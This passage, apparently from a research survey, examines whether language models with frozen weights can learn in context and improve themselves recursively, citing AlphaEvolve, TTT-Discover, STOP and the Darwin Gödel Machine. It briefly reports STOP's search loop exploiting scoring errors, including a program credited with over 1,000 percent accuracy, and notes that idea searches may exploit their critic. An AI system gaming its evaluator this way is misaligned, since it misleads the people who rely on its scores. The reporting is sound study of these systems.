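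No theorem rules out a frozen model learning in context. Byrnes accepts this, since a model can in a trivial sense simulate any computer by writing out its steps, but he thinks it is irrelevant to what models can do in practice. A rough calculation supports him, at least for direct simulation. Suppose a frozen model simulated a learner with one million weights through one million updates by writing out all the weights after each update, at one token per weight. This would take $10^{12}$ tokens, or more than 300 years at 100 tokens per second, and a context window of a million tokens would hold only one copy of the weights. A sensible procedure would record far less, but it would no longer simulate that learner, and the dispute is over whether it would learn as much.

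TC⁰ doesn't help Byrnes much either. It describes how difficulty grows with input length, so it can't be used to determine whether 80 layers are too few for a particular textbook. It also doesn't measure how much information gets through each written token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits from the last layer back to the first, while the activations that produce it consist of thousands of numbers. Later tokens can still use the earlier layers' cached activations, but the deepest results have to pass through the written tokens.

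Some participants in the discussion considered a transformer whose first layer could read the last layer's activations from the previous token, which might let more information pass from one token to the next. Sceptics objected that the first layer's weights would still not contain the new concepts. Others replied that the weights would only have to contain a rule for learning, and that the understanding would happen in the activations. Byrnes granted that a network with a billion numbers of running memory could in principle imitate another network's billion weights as they changed, but he didn't believe that training would ever find such a solution or that it would run without enormous overhead.

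### Experiments on in-context reinforcement learning

Some researchers say they have already trained networks that imitate a learner after their weights are frozen. Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced the best-known method, algorithm distillation, in 2022. They recorded the full training histories of reinforcement learning agents on many related tasks and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved over successive attempts at tasks it had not been trained on.

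Byrnes considers this result misleading, because the new tasks were too simple and too similar to the old ones. In one group of tasks, the agent has to find an invisible goal in a small room. A network that has already learned to search until it gets a reward, and then go straight back to the same place, will improve in every new room just by learning where the goal is. Byrnes thinks the field keeps confusing what a student network learns about the task from its teacher with what it learns about how to learn.

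A commenter offered a later study, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, as a counterexample. The researchers took an agent's training history on one task and scrambled the observations and actions in many random ways, so that the network could not rely on memorised moves. They reported that the resulting network could learn quite different tasks, though fairly basic ones. The commenter also initially thought one graph showed the network outperforming the agent it had learned from. Byrnes objected that the graph covered only 31 attempts, and that the network had probably trained on a much longer history, in which the agent went on to do better. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph, and became less sure of the study's other results too.

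As a test, Byrnes suggested cutting off the training histories well before the teacher has finished improving, then seeing whether the frozen student discovers strategies that the teacher hadn't found by that point. He found no such result in the papers he read, and took its absence as a sign that the method doesn't work. The absence is suspicious but not conclusive, since the researchers may never have run the test.

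Similarity between training and test tasks is a weaker objection to another system, OmniRL. Its developers trained it on many randomly generated decision problems, and it then adapted to standard test tasks it had not seen. But it handles only tasks with a limited set of distinct situations and moves, and on the test tasks it did no better than good agents trained specifically for them.

One commenter built a small example, with AI help, that does show a frozen network imitating a learning rule for longer than it had in training. The task was to choose repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. A standard rule for this, UCB, picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

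$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has chosen it, and $t$ is the number of choices so far. The second term favours options that the player has rarely tried. The network trained on runs of 50 choices and, according to the commenter, kept learning successfully up to the hundredth. Nobody seems to have checked this independently. Even if it holds up, the rule needs only two numbers per option and a count of choices, so the network had very little to keep in its activations. A learner with millions of weights would be a much harder thing to imitate, and the published experiments come nowhere near it.

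### Models that have never met a subject

To test Byrnes's prediction directly, researchers have to train a model from scratch on restricted text so that it never learns the subject. They can't just ask a current model to pretend. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later years.

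*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes closest to testing a model on a whole field missing from its training. The researchers trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text published before 1931. That text predates digital computers, so the model should know nothing about programming. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in its context window, then asked it to write new ones, with 100 tries at each problem. It solved some of them, but all its correct programs were either single simple lines or small changes to one of the examples. In the best case, the window contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

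Models of the same design trained on web text did far better, though web text includes a lot of code. The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily with scale. These results fit Byrnes's prediction, but they don't test it properly. The model had example programs but no textbook to explain them, and it was much weaker than current reasoning models. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which shows that some later text had slipped into its training data. It can't be used for the linear algebra experiment either, because mathematicians were writing about matrices well before 1931.

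In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) restricted the level of the training text instead of its date. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on material suitable for American elementary schools, up to fifth grade, and filtered out more advanced concepts and vocabulary. Making the model larger helped with elementary mathematics and a little with sixth- and seventh-grade problems, but had almost no effect on eighth-grade problems. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade problems as a comparable model trained on unfiltered text. In-context learning helped it use what it had learned in training, but didn't extend its abilities to more advanced material.

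The other half of the experiment weakens this apparent support for Byrnes. Li and colleagues also trained the finished model further, with reinforcement learning that changed its weights. This too brought only modest gains on the advanced problems, whether the training questions were elementary or came from an unfiltered set that included harder ones. Within the amounts of training they tried, changing the weights worked no better than leaving them alone. The obstacle may therefore have been how little the model knew to begin with, and a frozen model with broader initial training might do better.

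Some evidence suggests that earlier education matters in this way. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic without the number zero and then introduced it. Models that had first trained on ordinary language learned the new concept faster. It isn't clear what they carried over from language, though the word "nothing" is one candidate. A model that lacks linear algebra but knows the rest of mathematics would have far more to draw on than these models did.

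The best evidence against this argument is an experiment by Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a model with only 300 million weights on artificial sequences, with no human language in the training data. A different randomly generated program produced each sequence, so the model could predict a sequence only by working out its rules from the part already seen. They then froze its weights and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages, including English, Hindi and Chinese. At the start, the model needed the full eight bits to encode each byte of text, no better than guessing at random among the 256 possible values. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language.

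The same frozen model also learned some arithmetic from examples. After 8,192 example pairs of three-digit numbers, it identified the larger of two new numbers 97 percent of the time when one was twice the other, and 68 percent of the time when their ratio was 14 to 15. Most of its layers use a form of linear attention, so they keep a running state much like the matrix in the calculation above.

This is a serious problem for the view that a frozen network can only use what its training data contained. The model's weights held no language, yet it learned a good deal about each language from the text in its window, because its training had taught it to learn. But Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich measured prediction, and a model can predict text well from spelling, common words and recurring phrases without grasping anything that the text explains. They didn't test whether the model could learn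 a concept from a Wikipedia article and use it on a new problem, which Byrnes says a frozen model can't do.

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that could settle the matter. Researchers would train a capable reasoning model without linear algebra and make two copies. One copy would keep its weights frozen and get linear algebra textbooks in its context window, while the other would train on them. Both would then try problems that the books don't solve. If only the copy trained on the books succeeded, the result would strongly support Byrnes, and if the frozen copy did equally well, his prediction would be wrong. If both failed, the result would be as ambiguous as Li and colleagues' result. The experiment would be expensive and hard to do cleanly, because linear algebra is used so widely in physics, statistics and computer science that removing it would leave the model with large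 gaps in those subjects.

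## Discovery with a frozen model and a growing record of results

Frozen models have already made discoveries by building on their own earlier results. A scaffold stores the results outside the model and puts some of them back into the context window for the next attempt. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

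### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user.
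3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes edits to the parent program.
4. The software applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the same system, compares the loop to natural selection. The model supplies the mutations, and the evaluator measures fitness.

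AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer, better ones. The models' weights stayed fixed, so whatever AlphaEvolve learned about a problem was in the database. The database keeps some weaker programs that work differently, because the search would keep refining one idea if the software always returned the highest-scoring program.

For many mathematical problems, the programs search for solutions instead of encoding them directly. Each program gets a fixed time, for instance 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. The programs that succeeded early in a run were good at making large gains from a random start, while later ones were good at making fine adjustments to a nearly optimal solution.

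### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that needed fewer than 49 and could be nested in the same way.

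Saving one multiplication in 49 is a small gain, but it compounds when the method is nested. For matrices of size 1,024 (4⁵), the count falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, a reduction of about 10 percent. The program that produced these matrix multiplication results came from 15 successive mutations of the starting program, which changed the optimisation method, the starting values and the measure of error.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

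The result closest to recursive self-improvement is a faster kernel for training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile size. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them to time each candidate rule on real chips, and kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule did, and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for such work.

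Gemini models with frozen weights helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But ten such gains in a row would shorten training by less than 10 percent, and Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and the feedback loop as taking months. Sunehag's definition of recursive gain also requires an improvement to make the next one easier to find, and a faster kernel doesn't obviously do that.

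The method does seem to depend on the stored results. Novikov and colleagues tested a version that gave the model the same initial program every time instead of earlier results from the database. With the same computing budget, it did significantly worse on both problems they tried. They also tested a feature closer to recursion, in which the model writes instructions for later prompts as well as programs, and the software keeps the useful instructions in a separate database. Results got worse without this feature too. A frozen model had therefore improved part of the procedure for making improvements, though only within one kind of problem.

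Other groups have reproduced the general approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Notes as a substitute for learning

Most work doesn't produce a database of scored programs, but the blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more generally that written records can replace weight updates. When a model finishes a task, it writes short notes, such as a customer's preferred language or the location of the files, that stay in the context window of every later session. It also writes longer documentation that later sessions can look up when needed.

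The post includes a rough calculation with invented numbers, in which a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half fills up after 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them. The calculation shows only that the notes would fit, not that the model would use half a million tokens of them well.

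The post's author admits that such notes don't work very well yet, and gives a plausible explanation. To write a good note, a model has to separate information it gained in this session from information it already had, then predict what a new session will lack. To use a note well, it has to recognise when the note is irrelevant. Developers could train both skills by having one session write notes, giving them to new sessions on similar and dissimilar tasks, and rewarding the model according to how well those sessions do. A small length penalty would stop the notes from growing without limit. The author had not tried this.

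The post also distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, meaning better at working things out from little information. The author expects notes to supply the information, but expects "real intelligence gains" to come from the next generation of models. For recursive self-improvement, this view is closer to the successor claim than to the memory claim. An AI research assistant with excellent notes would avoid old mistakes, but it would get better at having good ideas only with retraining.

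### Background reflection on stored ideas

A model might also produce new ideas if it kept returning to the record between tasks. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern suggests a loop in which the software picks two recorded ideas at random and a model looks for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that score well enough are added to the record, where later rounds can combine them with other ideas.

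A store of $n$ ideas contains $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs, and one more idea adds 1,000. Nearly all of these pairs will be useless, which makes the process expensive. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that it might multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20. He thinks companies might still pay this to produce training data for later, cheaper models.

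Gwern reports no experiment, and it is doubtful that the critic could filter ideas accurately enough. Suppose one pair in 1,000 leads to a good idea, and the critic accepts every good idea but also 1 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 pairs, the store gains 100 good ideas and 999 bad ones. If the loop then draws pairs from these new entries, fewer than one in a hundred will combine two good ideas. Gwern notes a related problem, that the search may find ideas that exploit the critic's errors, and raises the possibility of outside review before anything is saved.

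He proposed the loop partly to explain why language models had not yet made a major breakthrough. He also suggested that being frozen might be enough to explain this, since he knew of no person with anterograde amnesia who had produced major novel work. Models have since produced important results in mathematics, apparently without daydreaming, so there is now less to explain. The loop might still be useful for finding questions that nobody has thought to ask.

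### The same search with weight updates

Search with a frozen model works, but it might work better if the model also trained on its own attempts. Two groups have tested this directly. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of the AlphaEvolve loop around a single small open model. They kept the weights frozen in some runs and updated them by reinforcement learning after every batch of 512 programs in others. They tried models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights on up to four mathematical problems, with three runs of each kind.

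The runs with weight updates did better on every problem, even though the frozen runs eventually made about one and a half to three times as many attempts. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. With the smaller model, the best run with updates reached 2.52, and the best frozen run reached 2.25. With the larger model, the best totals were 2.6359857 with updates and 2.6359834 frozen, both above AlphaEvolve's 2.6358628. There may have been little left to gain on this problem. On another problem, where lower is better, the larger model's best results were 1.493 with updates and 1.508 frozen, a difference of about 1 percent.

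*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a larger open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its method, TTT-Discover, has the model make 512 attempts at a single problem, then updates a small set of added weights, and repeats this 50 times. One run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits a model that will do many tasks. For a discovery, one excellent attempt is enough, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model to raise

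$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for an attempt and $\beta$ determines how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 1, while a risky one earns 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The risky strategy has the lower average, 0.5. But with $\beta = 2$, the formula gives 2 for the cautious strategy and about 7.7 for the risky one, so training favours taking the risk.

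As controls, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the frozen model 25,600 independent attempts at each problem, as many as in a TTT-Discover run. On some problems they also ran OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts. The table gives the frozen model's best result from these controls on each problem.

| Problem | Best human result | Same model, frozen | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
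|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50719 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9449 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Kernel for an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | none | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
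| Production-planning contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.70 | none | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat the frozen version of the same model on every problem in the table, but OpenEvolve's long prompts put frozen search at a disadvantage because they often left the model too little room to finish its answer. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model beat AlphaEvolve with independent attempts alone. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover was not reliably better than the best human entry.

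A further experiment on the first kernel separates the effect of the record from that of the weight updates. With frozen weights and every attempt starting from scratch, the best kernel took 5,352 microseconds. Without a record, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this only to 5,329, and TTT-Discover's own training rule only to 5,274. With frozen weights and a record of earlier programs to reuse, the time fell to 2,061. The full method, which combined reuse with weight updates, reached 1,203, faster than the best human kernel at 1,371. Most of the improvement came from the record, but frozen search with a record stopped improving while its best kernel was still much slower than the human one.

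ThetaEvolve shows the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues trained the model but had it start every attempt from the initial program, it did worse than a frozen model that could reuse earlier programs. Both groups give similar explanations. A model is very unlikely to write an excellent program in one attempt, so it has to make a series of smaller improvements, each starting from a program in the record.

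With the same model and the same number of attempts, then, search with weight updates found things that frozen search did not. It is less clear whether this holds with equal computation, because TTT-Discover's runs used extra computation for training. Wang and colleagues gave their frozen runs more attempts to compensate and still found an advantage for training, but only in small models.

Frozen systems with stronger models also came close to TTT-Discover's results. In the production-planning contest, one that used Google's and OpenAI's best models of the time scored within 0.005 percent of TTT-Discover. AlphaEvolve remained ahead on the second autocorrelation inequality. Weight updates made a weaker model perform about as well on these problems as a stronger frozen one, so the updates were valuable but not indispensable here. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison with a frontier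 model.

TTT-Discover's weight updates also serve a single problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues make no attempt to keep the updated model good at anything else. Wang and colleagues trained a model on circle packing, froze it, and used it in new searches. Those searches improved faster than searches with the original model, both on circle packing and on problems the model had not trained on. This looks more like recursive gain, because the training seems to have improved the model's general ability to improve programs. But since the model was frozen in the new searches, the result supports the successor claim as much as the weight-update claim.

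A system can also combine the two approaches. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes updating only a small model that suggests the general direction of a change, while a much larger model with fixed weights writes the program. If this worked well in general, a research system could learn during operation even though its most capable model stayed frozen.

### Mathematical discoveries in 2026

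The mathematical results of 2026 go well beyond better constructions for problems with a numerical score. In July the research organisation Epoch AI judged that AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, though these varied in importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart.

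Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that solved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques led to solutions of other important problems. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

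Outsiders know little about how Astra produced these ten results. OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000 and published a 62-page retelling of the model's reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. It isn't clear whether the $2,000 includes failed attempts. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, describes the process as little more than giving the model a list of open problems. He also cites a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since reproduced one of the results in ordinary chat sessions. Perhaps existing models could have found it earlier if someone had asked. But knowing that a problem is within reach helps a good deal, and Astra didn't have that advantage.

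In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested models under fixed conditions. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. The AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent). This is much less impressive than ten advances in one announcement, but the announcement omitted the number of problems Astra had failed to solve.

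By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to a list kept by Epoch AI (2026). The list includes solutions found without AI, so it can't be used as a score for AI. In Epoch AI's own runs, each model gets one attempt per problem and up to 72 hours. These runs can show how far a model gets by building on its own work within one attempt, but not whether solving one problem helps it with the next.

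The same question arises for the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. Their number doesn't show whether the model built on its earlier results. If later manuscripts depend on theorems from earlier ones, they are evidence that a record can sustain a research programme. If the model wrote each manuscript independently, it made many separate discoveries but gained nothing from any of them.

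So far, the discoveries look more like new combinations of known ideas than new concepts. The proof reported in Quanta Magazine, for example, connected a problem to an existing branch of mathematics. Byrnes could accept this, since he argues only that frozen models can't work fluently with concepts missing from their weights. But a connection that leads to several further solutions within days is an important discovery by any ordinary standard. There is also no agreed test for when a combination of known ideas counts as a new concept.

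Weight updates didn't obviously produce new concepts either. TTT-Discover's best kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries, though the competition's organisers thought it carried the strategy out better. TTT-Discover's bound for the first autocorrelation inequality came from standard optimisation methods and an approach mathematicians had already published. These experiments therefore can't settle whether learning during operation is necessary for forming concepts.

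### Why the method needs an automatic checker

In all these searches, the evaluator makes up for many of the flaws in the model's reasoning. Even if the model proposes a hundred edits for bad reasons, the search advances if one works and the evaluator scores it correctly. Without reliable scores, errors would enter the record and later attempts would build on them. Novikov and colleagues call this dependence on an automated evaluator the main limitation of AlphaEvolve, which can't handle problems that require experiments by hand.

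TTT-Discover also requires an evaluator whose scores show degrees of success. A single check at the end, as with a proof in Lean, can confirm a discovery but provides very little guidance for this kind of search. If 512 attempts at a proof all fail and score zero, the scores provide no basis for favoring any of them in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore restricted their method to problems with continuous rewards, and they name problems with all-or-nothing rewards as the most important subject for future work.

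An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues found that several errors in AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for one of the autocorrelation problems made it score a different problem from the intended one. For the cell data, Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee better biology. Even a proof that Lean accepts establishes only its formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the announced result, as Zvi points out about Astra's results.

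People still decide much of what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on experts who used AlphaEvolve and often learned what their problem required only when they saw unsuitable solutions. Over many months, they discovered hidden constraints and adjusted the scoring until the system produced valid results. The experts learned which questions to ask through this process, while the database stored the programs.

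In AI research, the computing time needed to check a candidate varies enormously. A computer can time a kernel almost at once, but to test a new training method, developers may have to train a model. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. TTT-Discover tries 25,600 candidates in one run, which would take 2.56 million hours at that rate. Testing whether an improvement in a small model carries over to a large one would take additional time.

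## Systems that rewrite their own tools but not their model

AlphaEvolve used frozen models to improve programs that solve outside problems. An agent's scaffold is also a program, and it can be scored by how well the agent performs with it, so a frozen model can search for a better scaffold in much the same way. If the better scaffold also makes the search more effective, each gain could make further gains easier without changing the weights, as the memory claim requires.

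### An improver applied to its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built what they describe as the first system of this kind to use a language model. It starts with a short program, the improver, which takes a solution to some task and a function that scores solutions. The improver asks a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best one. Because it is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. Write $I_t$ for the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ for the language model and $\hat u$ for a function that scores improvers. Then

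$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u, I_{t-1}, L).$$

An improver's score, $\hat u$, is the average quality of the solutions it returns on practice tasks. Each improver produces the next, and the language model $L$ stays the same in every round.

In the practice task, the program had to predict whether certain bits in a new ten-bit string added up to an odd number. It was not told which bits counted, and some of the example answers were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then used one of the better improvers, without further changes, on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

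With weaker models, the same loop made results worse on average. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65 percent against 61), but only three of its 25 runs (12 percent) gained 3 percent or more. One method it generated replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to a short solution but ruined the longer improver. In other runs, the loop settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which made further improvement impossible. Results with Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly, partly because it mostly made harmless changes such as better documentation.

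The loop also exploited errors in the scoring. In an early version, one program was scored at over 1,000 percent accuracy because it returned its answers in an unexpected format. Zelikman and colleagues did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a frozen model and the Python code around it. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

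1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent adds this improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks, ten at first and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

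The choice of parent favours agents that do well and have few working offspring. An agent with success rate $\alpha$ and $n$ such offspring gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once the agent has four offspring. An agent that solves 20 percent of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so the search still occasionally returns to weak agents.

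Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single piece of text. They also started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose among them.

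The controls are more informative than the gains. The table gives success rates in percent. The Polyglot column covers a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

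Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad edit damaged the only agent available to make the next edit. The archive allowed the system's best agent on SWE-bench to have two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

The version in which the first agent makes every edit matters most for recursion, because the scaffolds in the archive can improve but the agent that edits them can't. This version gained quickly at first, then levelled off and ended 10 or 11 points below the full system. The share of new agents that could still edit code also suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. On SWE-bench, that share was 51.3 percent in the full system and 32.5 percent when the first agent made every edit.

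This is some evidence of recursive gain with frozen weights, but the difference on Polyglot is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in that one run is unlikely to explain it. The unequal budgets are a bigger problem, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues also don't show that improvements became easier to find as the run went on, which Sunehag's definition requires. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, so part of the improvement process stayed fixed.

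A scaffold developed with one model can also improve the performance of another. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, though, the scaffold that had evolved with o3-mini raised the Claude models' scores by little more than one point each. Perhaps it mostly made up for weaknesses that those models didn't have.

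### Gains on unseen tasks

When a system selects scaffolds by their benchmark scores, some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running their best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 percent of tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the first agent. Their best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, solving only 24.5 percent of tasks, compared with the first agent's 20 percent.

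Their method also assumes that a good coding agent is good at improving coding agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on this assumption. This system guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants), so an agent with a mediocre score can still rank high if its descendants do well.

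*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* applies the idea to AI research with AIDE², a system in which an outer loop rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does research tasks in an inner loop. The inner agent uses one set of scores in its search, and the outer loop grades it on scores held back from that search. On held-out benchmarks, which the outer loop had not optimised for, the resulting agents matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. But this comparison can't show whether each gain made the next one easier.

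*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests in more detail where such gains come from. A frozen model wrote programs that let a simulated two-armed robot handle objects on a cluttered table. The model tried each program on some table layouts and revised it. Bai and colleagues then compared versions on hidden layouts and never showed the model the results.

In all eight comparisons, a revised program was better than one the model had rewritten from scratch. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about once in 256 times. But revision gets several tries, and a revised program beat the best of several fresh attempts in only five of eight comparisons, which could easily be chance. Bai and colleagues also tested a version in which the model inherited the old program and could practise with it, but did not receive the system's feedback on how it had performed.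 The results showed that most of the advantage over rewriting came from having the old program to start from. The feedback seemed to add a little more, in three out of three comparisons, but this too could be chance.

The finished programs ran without a model. Three of them succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new layouts, so the model's work had lasting use. But most of the programs that passed came from a first draft, and for three of the seven tasks the model never produced a program that was safe and reliable enough. The model also kept writing and repairing programs in the same way, so Bai and colleagues don't claim that it got better at improving them.

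### Why gains under a ceiling must shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent with frozen weights must eventually level off, though its improvement can speed up before then. They describe the agent as a pair $(W, C)$ of frozen weights $W$ and a changeable scaffold $C$, and compare it to a craftsman who can improve his workshop but not his hands.

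Suppose first that the scaffold is fixed too, and that nothing the agent can produce with it scores above $B$. Write $V_0$ for the quality of its first draft and $\eta_t$ for the gain in round $t$. After any number of rounds $T$,

$$V_0 + \eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_T \le B.$$

The gains therefore sum to at most $B - V_0$. For any positive number $c$, at most $(B-V_0)/c$ rounds can bring a gain of $c$ or more, since the gains from any more such rounds would sum to more than $B - V_0$. This is true however small $c$ is, so the gains must shrink to zero.

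In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with a score of 0.40 and gains 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05, with each gain half the previous one. If this pattern continues, the total gain approaches 0.40, so the score approaches 0.80 but never passes it. After three rounds, the score is 0.75, and the next round would add 0.025.

Instead, the agent writes a tool that runs each of the project's tests in isolation. Some of the tests had been failing at random, so the agent could not tell whether certain repairs worked. With the tool, it can check those repairs, and the limit rises to 0.95 without any change to the model's weights. If the agent still closes half of the remaining gap in each round, its next gain is 0.10, four times what the earlier trend predicted.

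Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume a final ceiling, $V^*(W)$, which is the best quality these weights allow with any scaffold the model could build. If $V^*(W)$ is 0.96 in the example, all later tools together can raise the limit by only 0.01. The derivation applies again with $B = V^*(W)$, so the gains must shrink to zero however often the agent rewrites its scaffold. Only a change in the weights or the model's architecture can raise $V^*(W)$.

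A system that runs several agents on one problem and chooses among their answers can't do better on that problem than its best agent. Over many problems, agents that solve different ones can together do better than any single agent, if the system can reliably pick out the right answers. If it can't, it might take a majority vote, but this fails whenever most of the agents are wrong. In a test with 30 agents built on two Claude models, there were 23 tasks out of 55 that most agents failed, and every round had at least one task that no agent solved.

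### How much the ceiling argument proves

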